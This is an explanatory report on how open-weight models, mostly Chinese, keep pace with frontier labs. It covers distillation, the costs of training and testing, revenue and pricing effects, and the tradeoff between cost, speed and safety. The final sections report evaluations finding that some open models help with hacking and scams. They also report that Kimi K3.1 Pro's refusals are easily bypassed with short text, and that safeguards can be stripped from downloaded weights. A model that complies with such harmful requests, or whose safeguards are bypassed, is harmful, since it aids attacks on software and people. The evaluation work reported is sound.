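Published methods save a follower some of the experiments needed to work out the details. Lambert argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that Chinese developers benefit especially from each other's work. They publish their methods and build on one another's, whereas in Silicon Valley technical secrets spread mostly through conversations between friends. But the leading companies can read the Chinese papers too, so they also save money. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that published methods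 don't save followers very much.

Downloading an open base model saves far more. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 96 percent of V3's GPU-hours. A company that starts from somebody else's weights skips this stage. American companies do this too. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. This is a cheap way to get a good model, but it is less useful for advancing the open frontier. Moonshot could hardly have started K3 from another company's weights, because no earlier open model was as large.

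Experienced staff bring followers knowledge that papers rarely contain, such as which promising ideas failed. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, for instance. But researchers also move to the leaders, which pay better. Epoch AI finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Nobody has measured how much money hiring saves followers, and it may help the leaders more overall.

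### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

V3 was cheap mostly because of its design. It is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many small networks, of which only a few work on any given token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them at a time. A common rule of thumb gives the training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

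If V3 had used all its parameters for every token, training would have taken 18 times as many operations. Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. That alone is enough to explain why training Llama 3.1 took 11 times as many GPU-hours.

DeepSeek published this design, so its rivals could adopt it too. A good algorithm gives followers an advantage over leaders only if the leaders are slow to use it or have already paid to train a model without it.

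Followers also gain a little just by starting later. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and they attribute about a factor of three to better algorithms. Their figures are for running models, but if training algorithms improve at the same rate, a company that starts four months later needs 1.4 times less compute (the cube root of three). Cheaper chips save less than another 10 percent over the same period if their cost per operation falls by 25 percent a year, as Matsuoka (2026) assumes in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*. Together, these savings cut the cost by a little over a third, far less than a factor of ten.

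### What distillation saves

Strictly, distillation means training a student model to match all the probabilities its teacher assigns to possible next words. A company that can only use a rival's product usually can't see these probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use the word more loosely, for training on the teacher's answers alone.

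Training a model on a stronger model's outputs can take little data. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples from R1. Epoch AI estimates that these contained about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of V3's pre-training data. The largest of the Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97 percent. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 62 percent to R1's 72 percent. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 percent in mathematics but only 34 percent in science. Small models seem to learn how to work through problems more easily than they acquire broad knowledge.

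As a result, the savings depend heavily on which abilities the follower wants. Epoch AI finds that distillation can cut the compute needed for the mathematics test by a factor of a hundred or more, but only several-fold for the science test. For broad ability, the analysis offers a weak guess of a several-fold saving, which is not enough to make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, a fully open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it can't explain the whole saving.

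No one seems to have estimated how many months distillation takes off the lag. One can convert Epoch AI's guess into months, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose that distillation cuts a follower's compute needs by a factor of three. If the frontier's training compute grows 2.5 times a year, as Matsuoka assumes, that saving equals about 14 months of growth. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, it equals only six or seven months. Both figures assume that a follower that couldn't use distillation would do nothing else to compensate, so the real effect is probably smaller.

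ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, might one day provide a better, though imperfect, test of how much distillation helps. It reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Comparing its lag with those of Moonshot and DeepSeek would not isolate the effect of distillation, because ByteDance differs from them in many other ways, including its wealth and its enormous supply of video data.

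### The dispute over distillation

Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, which is generally accepted, but distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service is disputed. In January 2025, after R1 came out, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had done this with ChatGPT.

The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers: more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the developers had concentrated on programming, tool use and reasoning. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

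The accusations continued through the year. In June, Anthropic accused people connected with Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had found. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation for Kimi K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at first thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. American security agencies had named six Chinese companies earlier that month.

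In 2025, DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although its base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

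In September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the practice is common. Thinking Machines, an American company, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. But the cases are not quite equivalent, because Moonshot publishes K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic forbids the use it complained about.

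Sources disagree about how much distillation contributed, which is a separate question from whether it broke the rules. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models. It has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with them and supports the export controls that limit their access to chips. It also published totals rather than the records behind them, which makes the claim hard to check. Lambert, who has no such interest, also thinks distillation explains much of how open models keep up. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new reasoning model a very good start but denies that they are the main reason for Chinese progress.

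Anthropic's numbers give the sceptics some support. At Epoch AI's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion tokens from Claude, less than half of what it used to train its Qwen students. MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion, which could improve a model considerably. Yet Moonshot, with about a quarter of MiniMax's volume, went on to make the stronger model. Z.ai, which made the best open model of June 2026, was not on the February list, though Anthropic accused it later. These numbers are inconclusive because they cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, but they don't indicate that the companies that copied most made the best models.

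### Why copying answers may not be enough

A model that learns only from a teacher's answers may not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. This matters most in long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step. If every error is fatal, the model succeeds 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it can fix nine errors out of ten, it succeeds 90 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰).

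A strong teacher's transcripts contain few of the situations that a weaker student's mistakes lead to. If the student misreads a file at step 12, it may end up in a situation that the teacher never had to recover from. Reinforcement learning addresses this by having the student attempt the task many times and strengthening whatever it did in the successful attempts, some of which will include a mistake and a recovery.

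Lambert and Epoch AI both think strong reasoning models need to do this kind of trial and error themselves. There is little direct evidence, however, about recovery from mistakes. GLM-5.2's longer lag on AISI's simulated attacks fits the theory, but AISI couldn't tell whether poor recovery caused it.

Besides supplying answers, a teacher model can grade the student's own attempts or invent new tasks for it to practise on. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. A follower that uses a teacher for grading still has to pay for all the student's attempts, but it avoids some of the work of judging them.

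### What keeps followers behind

Even a follower that knew a leader's whole recipe on the day of release would need time and chips to use it. A training run might take three months, in Epoch AI's example, and the leader keeps improving during that time. Chips also limit how many experiments a follower can run. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. American export controls restrict the chips Chinese companies can buy, and DeepSeek's chief executive has called this a bigger problem than money.

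Secrecy makes it harder for followers to learn how frontier models are built. Google and others published most of their AI research until about 2022, and much of what made ChatGPT possible came from that work. The leading companies now reveal far less, and they tend to hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which would make very good training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

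Leaders can also withhold their strongest models, which leaves followers with weaker ones to learn from. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and the American government temporarily put export controls on both Mythos and Fable. The government also had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. Kimi K3 nevertheless arrived months earlier than expected, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks by then, so Moonshot had little time to learn from it. This suggests that a follower can come close to matching a model without much access to it, though Moonshot could still have learned a lot from older models.

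A lasting ban might not change much either. Interconnected, a blog on Chinese technology, expects it to set back some independent Chinese developers for a while but hardly affect the big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. Followers can also learn from open models. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best of these are now strong enough to serve as teachers, and no American company can cut off access to them.

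Reinforcement learning is probably the obstacle that has grown most. To train a model for office work or programming, a developer has to build practice environments, such as a simulated company with files, software and a way to mark the results. The model then has to attempt tasks in them a huge number of times. This was cheap in early 2025, when DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1 was about a twentieth of the cost of the base model. But tasks have since become longer, and every attempt means running the model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold each year, and they suggest that the cost of reinforcement learning may rise too.

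### Will the costs keep diverging?

Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher in Japan, projected in July 2026 that matching an old frontier model will keep getting cheaper while training a new one gets far more expensive. The projection starts from $1.5 billion for a frontier training run in 2026. It assumes that such runs use 2.5 times as much compute each year and that the cost of each operation falls by 25 percent a year:

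cost in 2030 = $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ ≈ $18 billion

If the shortage of memory chips continues and costs fall by only 10 percent a year, a new frontier model would cost $38 billion. Meanwhile, Matsuoka expects the price of reproducing the previous frontier's abilities to fall from tens of millions of dollars to about $5 million. A new frontier model would then cost thousands of times as much as a copy of an older one, up from about 40 times in 2026.

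The $18 billion estimate depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If companies only doubled compute each year, a frontier run in 2030 would cost under $8 billion. The $5 million figure covers only the distillation and reinforcement learning that a follower adds to an open base model, so somebody still has to pay for the base model and give it away. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta has wavered about publishing its own. If the other developers also stopped publishing theirs, followers would have to pay for pre-training themselves or build on increasingly old models.

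## Do open-weight models take revenue from the leading companies?

Open-weight models probably take some revenue from the leading companies and limit what those companies can charge, but nobody has measured how much revenue the leaders lose. The best data show that a new model loses most of its market share within months. They don't show how much of that share goes to open-weight models rather than other closed ones. Total spending on AI has also grown so fast that a company can lose share and still sell more than before.

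### How quickly a model loses its share

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from nearly every AI company. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles. The three economists rebuilt the weekly figures from archived copies of the site and multiplied them by list prices to estimate revenue for 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026. Each version's weights are fixed, so its performance doesn't change. If its share of revenue falls, the main reason is usually that customers have found something they prefer.

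The economists call a version "frontier" if it was among the most capable tenth of models on sale at its launch. They measure the decline in its revenue share from four weeks after launch, to give customers time to adopt it. From that point, the median frontier version lost half its share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks and about 96 percent within a year. GPT-4o, for example, reached 18 percent of the marketplace's revenue in 2024 but was below 1 percent a year after launch. Over its life, other companies released 74 models of similar or greater capability.

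How quickly a frontier version loses its share of use depends on the task. It loses half its share in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play. In translation, its share does not measurably decline, perhaps because an older model already translates well enough.

Zhang and colleagues measure these declines in log points, which are convenient because successive declines can be added together. After a fall of *x* log points, the remaining share is e⁻ˣ. Small falls are close to ordinary percentages, so a fall of 0.07 log points is about 7 percent. Large falls differ more from percentages, so a fall of 1 log point leaves 37 percent of the original amount and a fall of 3 leaves 5 percent.

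Frontier versions lose 0.070 log points a week on average. Four months, Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026, is about 17.4 weeks:

share left = e^(−0.070 × 17.4) ≈ 0.30

This slightly overstates the loss, because the lag is counted from launch and the economists start counting four weeks later. After adjusting for that, about 39 percent of the share is left when an average open-weight replica arrives. More is left when a replica arrives unusually fast. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and a typical frontier version still has about 70 percent of its share after 64 days.

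A model has usually lost most of its share before an open model matches it. Open models may still contribute to that loss, because customers may switch to one that is weaker but much cheaper. Customers may also switch to another company's closed model.

### Who takes the share?

Zhang and colleagues looked at 28 frontier models that were still on sale a year after launch. Of the share these models lost, 84 percent went to newer models from other companies and 14 percent to newer models from the same company. The same-company figure rises to about a third if customers tend to stay with one developer when they upgrade. Changes in the prices of older models explained almost none of the loss.

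As a baseline, the economists use models at least 26 weeks old whose prices haven't changed. They assume these models' appeal is constant, so any fall in their combined share shows how much more attractive the alternatives have become. The result is fairly stable for minimum ages from 12 to 45 weeks, with rivals taking 76 to 90 percent. With a minimum age of a year, the figure drops to 53 percent, but few models in the data are old enough to make that a good test.

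The finding about prices means only that companies rarely change the price of a model already on sale. If a new open model enters at a tenth of the usual price and many customers switch to it, the method counts this as a gain by a newer rival. The study therefore can't show whether customers switched for quality or to save money.

It also does not separate the newer rivals into open and closed ones. Closed companies may have taken much of the revenue, at least until May 2026. Anthropic earned more than any other developer in 106 of 116 weeks, with between a third and two thirds of the total, and only three developers stayed above 5 percent throughout the last year of that period. Anthropic's new releases also displaced its older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had over 80 percent of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's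 release, though rivals launched comparable models in the same weeks.

### If every closed developer stood still

The study does contain one estimate of the pressure from open models alone. It comes from a formula for how fast a model that has stopped improving loses share:

rate of loss = sensitivity to capability × share held by improving alternatives × growth in capability

The sensitivity of share to capability is 2.74, so a model one standard deviation more capable than another gets about 15 times its share, other things being equal. Frontier capability rises by 1.03 standard deviations a year. The share held by improving alternatives depends on which developers stop improving their models.

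| Who stops improving | Share held by improving alternatives | Rate of loss (log points a year) | Loss after a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, while its rivals keep pace | 98% | 2.78 | 94% |
| One company | 73% | 2.07 | 87% |
| Every closed company | 19% | 0.53 | 41% |

Where the economists can check the formula, its prediction is close to their direct accounting. For a single version, the formula predicts a loss of 2.78 log points to all other products in the first year, and the direct accounting gives 2.56.

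The 0.53 estimate is a poor measure of competition from the best open models. To estimate the open option's share, Zhang and colleagues combine free versions, models that they couldn't match to benchmark scores, and many small ones. They count the paid versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as rivals instead. Taken at face value, the results imply that the open-weight option accounts for about a fifth of the total pressure on a model.

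The share of this catch-all group fell, averaging 27 percent up to May 2025 and 15 percent afterwards, although the best open model roughly halved its distance from the frontier over the whole period. In the economists' model, narrowing the gap by that much should instead raise the open option's share from 19 to 39 percent and the pressure from 0.53 to 1.09 log points a year.

The 0.53 is also only the starting rate. If closed models stopped improving while open ones continued, the open models would soon be better, and customers would leave the closed companies faster. In the same demand model, the open option's market share would rise from 19 percent to about 80 percent after a year, and the closed companies would lose three quarters of their share. That calculation assumes that open developers would improve just as quickly with nobody ahead of them to learn from, which seems unlikely.

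### A smaller share of a bigger market

A model version can lose 90 percent of its share of a market's revenue without earning less if the market grows enough. Total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version that lasted the year earned only 8 percent less at the end than it had four weeks after launch.

That figure is probably too optimistic for the leading companies' business as a whole, because OpenRouter has grown faster than they have. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, a version's sales would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent. The result also depends on which versions count as "frontier". When the economists instead defined the frontier as the most capable tenth of each week's new models, the median version's sales fell by 39 percent even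 on OpenRouter.

OpenRouter's customers also switch models more readily than most, since they can do it by editing one line of a program and many of them use several models at once. The data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly because they have to test a new model first. The data also don't include people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. A developer usually moves those users to its newest model on the day of release, so the old version stops earning revenue but the developer keeps the customers.

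A company can therefore do well even though each of its models quickly loses value. When a developer pulled ahead with a new release, its lead in capability shrank by only 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or 40 to 50 percent. The economists found no measurable decline over the year in the extra revenue that came with the lead, although their estimate is imprecise.

But the company has to keep paying for new models. At a 60 percent profit margin on sales, a version must reach annual revenue of about three times its cost within a month of launch to pay for itself. A $1 billion training run would therefore need to bring in about $3 billion a year. Developers make this easier by building several versions on one pre-trained model and reusing what they learned.

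Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI companies invest too little, even though much of their spending just moves customers from one company to another. An improved model takes profit from rivals, which gives its developer a reason to overinvest. But it also gives customers value beyond what they pay, and the developer has no reason to count that extra value, so it tends to underinvest. The economists estimate that the profit taken from rivals is 74 percent of the extra value to customers, so the second effect is larger.

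Better open models would lower that figure to 51 percent, because more of the people who switch to an improved closed model would come from open models. In the economists' analysis, open models earn no profit, so no company loses profit when those users leave. The calculation covers profits, customers' benefits and the cost of computing. It doesn't include harm from accidents or misuse, so it can't show whether the race is too fast to be safe.

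### Do open models force prices down?

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Not all later open models have been as cheap. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the prices of the leading models in July 2026. The last column shows the cost of running every test in the Intelligence Index. This is a better guide to the real price than the price per token, because some models use far more tokens than others for the same task.

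| Model | Type | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3's price per token was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cost only 29 percent less to test because it generated about twice as many tokens as the median model. The cheapest model in the table is closed, so the leading companies would face some price pressure even if nobody published weights.

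The leading companies did not start a price war after DeepSeek released R1. Zhang and colleagues found that models on OpenRouter changed price less often than usual in the eight weeks after the release. They counted 17 price cuts among 246 paid models, and eight of the cuts were to models from DeepSeek or Meta. However, the models that had been most expensive relative to DeepSeek's V3 became about 9 percent cheaper on average.

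Prices fall mainly because new models offer more for the money. The economists estimate that the price of a given level of capability, adjusted for speed and other features, drops by 71 percent a year. Open models and the leading companies both contribute to this. In The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*, business customers credit both open models and cheaper new releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with holding down their bills.

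Publishing the weights makes a high price hard to sustain, because any hosting company can undercut the developer. Zhang and colleagues studied 43 open models sold by the developer and at least two other companies, and found that the developer typically charged 3.7 times as much as the cheapest host. DeepSeek raised its own price for output tokens in August 2026, by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 according to Mozilla, but customers who objected could look for another company running the same model.

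The industry analyst Patience argues in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open models can set the price without winning market share. If a customer can credibly threaten to switch, a closed company may offer a discount to keep that customer. The company then loses revenue but not market share, so market-share data would not show the loss.

### Customers who switch and customers who stay

Open models made most of their gains on OpenRouter during 2026. Taboga estimates how many tokens customers sent each week to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

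| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Despite the attention R1 received, the four companies' share hardly changed in the year after its release, then fell sharply within six months. Even so, customers used almost three times as many of the companies' tokens in July as in January.

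Their share of revenue must have fallen by less, because closed tokens cost more. Taboga cites a study of mid-2025 in which a million tokens cost $1.86 on average from closed models and $0.23 from open ones. If those prices still held in July 2026 and all the other tokens came from open models, the four companies' share of revenue would be:

(0.23 × $1.86) ÷ (0.23 × $1.86 + 0.77 × $0.23) ≈ 71 percent

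The same calculation for January 2026 gives 93 percent. These figures are rough because prices have changed and some of the other tokens came from smaller closed developers. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as customers moved to cheap Chinese models.

Those prices also show why open developers' small revenues are weak evidence that the leaders have lost little. When a customer moves a million tokens to an open model, the closed company loses $1.86 in revenue, but the open model's host receives only $0.23 and the customer saves the other $1.63. Moonshot's revenue was running at about $300 million a year in June 2026, but the leaders could have lost far more than that to Kimi. However, customers may use open models for work they would never have paid a closed company to do, which takes no revenue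 from the leaders.

Some well-known companies have moved some of their AI work to open models. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, describes two. AT&T, the American telephone company, processes about 45 billion tokens a day. It runs around 40 percent of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70 percent within a year. The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July its spending was running at $10 million a year. It now sends some of its users' requests to open models. Its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, thinks today's frontier models are good enough for about 90 percent of Tinder's tasks, which suggests the company will have little reason to pay for anything better once open models reach that level.

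The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, saving several million dollars. Open models also appear to be heavily used outside OpenRouter. SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume had probably grown by August.

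These companies may not be typical. Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open models were still far from the norm in large businesses. Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, said clients constantly asked about them but he did not see them in use "at scale". In a survey for Mozilla, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers who had given up on open models complained mostly about the work of running them, and cost did not distinguish these developers from those who stayed.

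Taboga explains this by pointing out that customers buy a service, which includes software that connects the model to their files, enough chips to answer quickly, and a supplier they can hold to a contract. Downloading the weights provides none of these. A bank or hospital may care especially about legal responsibility, but that concern can also favour open models. Kulp reports that open models are more popular in heavily regulated industries, perhaps because a company can run them on its own machines and keep its data there.

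If Taboga is right, AI may develop as business software did after free programs such as Linux spread in the 1990s. Established companies lost some of the market for basic software but earned money from support, hosting and products built on top of it. Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, now offers it on its cloud service. Companies that sold little besides the basic software did much worse, and AI developers that depend on selling tokens could too.

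### What investors expected

If investors expect open models to take revenue from the leading companies, those companies' shares should fall when a strong open model is released. This is hard to test because Anthropic and OpenAI were private when R1 and Kimi K3 came out. Taboga therefore compares the share prices of related companies. For K3, cryptocurrency exchanges also offered futures that let people bet on what Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth once they listed.

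| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI futures | Not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | Not available | −1.8% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

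After DeepSeek released R1, investors mainly sold shares in companies that supply computing power. Taboga thinks investors had concluded from DeepSeek's low costs that AI would need fewer chips. So far they have been wrong, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

K3 hurt other Chinese developers most. Z.ai had made the best open model before K3, and it had no large advertising or cloud computing business. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish models but are more diversified, lost only about 1 percent. The futures suggest traders saw K3 as a modest threat to OpenAI and a smaller one to Anthropic, but few people trade these contracts, so their prices are unreliable.

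None of these figures isolates the effect of a model's release. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip makers and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga chose the dates partly from press accounts of when prices had moved, which makes large movements more likely to appear. R1 had been out for a week by the Monday when Nvidia's shares crashed.

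*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) applies the same analysis to 47 releases, 23 open and 24 closed, following prices from 15 trading days before each announcement to 15 days after it. The clearest result is for the yield on 30-year US government bonds, the yearly return a buyer gets. Compared with its usual trend, the yield was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower after closed releases and 0.11 to 0.15 points higher after open ones.

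Yields rose after open releases and fell after closed ones, which suggests that investors expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently. But this is weak evidence about the leading companies' revenue. Yields might rise, for example, because open models encourage many more businesses to borrow and invest in AI. The rise is also less certain than the fall, and in some of Björkegren's checks it was hard to distinguish from chance.

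The results for shares bear more directly on the leading companies, but they are much weaker. For releases from 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When Björkegren added the 2025 releases, the difference for Google and Amazon became slightly positive, and many of the results were not statistically significant. The periods around different releases often overlap, so even a real loss of a few percent would be hard to detect.

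## Can a frontier project be cheap, fast and safe at once?

A frontier project probably can't be cheap, fast and safe at once, at least for now. A company can pay for most kinds of safety work, and some safeguards have become very cheap. But parts of the work take time however much the company spends, and when the replication lag is short, that time takes up a larger share of its lead. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, whatever the developer spent on them.

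### Making the question precise

The comparison only makes sense for a given level of capability, because a weak model is easy to build cheaply, quickly and safely. Cost here means the project's total spending, not just spending on the final training run, and safety means that little risk remains at release.

People who say that low cost, speed and safety conflict may only mean that a developer has to spend more money or time to reduce risk slightly, which is true of most developers most of the time. Or they may mean that no project can do acceptably well on all three. This is a much stronger claim, and a better safeguard or a looser limit on acceptable risk could make it false.

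### What safety effort costs

For the leading companies, waiting is probably the most expensive part of safety work. Testing took up only part of the nearly four months between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, since companies also use the time to build products and prepare data centres. An assessment alone can be much quicker. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, which covered safeguards and security as well as abilities, 22 days after Z.ai released the model.

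Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. If a new model would raise its sales by a tenth, each week of delay would cost about $130 million in revenue, enough to employ 260 testers for a year at $500,000 each.

When the lag is short, delaying a release uses up a larger share of the developer's lead. If open-weight developers match a model 93 days after its release, as in early December 2026, 30 more days of testing could use up about a third of the time in which the leader has no open rival. With a lag of a year, the same 30 days would use up only 8 percent. The actual loss is smaller, because many customers stay after a rival catches up, and a follower that learns from the leader's outputs also has to wait for the release.

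Screening requests used to take a lot of computing power, but now it takes little. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models that check conversations and block help with dangers such as biological weapons. The system it described in early 2025 added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the main model. A redesigned version in January 2026 added about 1 percent. If Anthropic spends 40 percent of its revenue on computing and the classifiers check everything, the old system would cost $1.6 billion a quarter at current sales and the new one about $70 million.

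The cost of protecting weights from theft is harder to estimate, and there seems to be no public figure for any leading company. In 2024 the research institute RAND described five levels of security for weights, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach that level and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

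Safety effort also includes giving up sales. Ordinary refusals cost little. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers made its model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of normal traffic, and the newer ones refuse about 0.05 percent. Ruling out a whole use or group of customers can cost far more. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic would not let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using them, and the Pentagon designated the company a security risk. Anthropic is still fighting the designation in court and has warned investors that other customers may hold back.

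### Cheap and fast: the follower's position

Followers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai come closest to being cheap and fast. Safety testing adds proportionally more to their costs than to a leader's, because the cost of testing depends more on what a model can do than on what it cost to train. If thorough testing cost $50 million, it would add about 3 percent to the $1.5 billion that Matsuoka assumes for a frontier training run. The same testing would more than double a follower's bill, since Matsuoka estimates that reproducing the previous frontier's abilities costs about a fortieth as much as a frontier run, or $38 million.

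Evaluators have found weak safeguards in several of these companies' models. CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. A commentary in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, describes the models' safeguards as consistently weak and notes that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. The commentary argues for holding back Chinese developers, and stressing the worst results would help that case. CAISI calls GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". The model would help develop attacks on software, working as an agent, but it blocked some other kinds of harmful request.

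Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the same unevenness. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refuses nearly all direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that users can easily bypass those refusals. In AISI's tests on simulated company networks, the model did not refuse any of the hacking tasks, perhaps because a task on a test network looks more like legitimate security work than an openly harmful request does. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that a successful attack cost about $42 to run.

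Followers have also been slow to publish their own safety tests. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but did not publish a detailed safety evaluation until September, when the peer-reviewed version of its paper came out. CAISI's preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, carried out with AISI in July 2026, measured the model's hacking ability, which is little evidence of how well its safeguards work.

But a small budget may not be the main reason for any of this. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, and Özcan and colleagues point out that it released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Openness itself gives developers less reason to build strong safeguards, since users can remove them. Özcan and colleagues also cite research showing that users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident.

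### Fast and safe: the expensive option

Anthropic is probably the clearest example of a company trying to be both fast and safe. It restricted Mythos for months while it worked on other models, and it could easily afford to. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. At that rate, the cash would last almost two years with no revenue, not counting further spending on chips and data centres.

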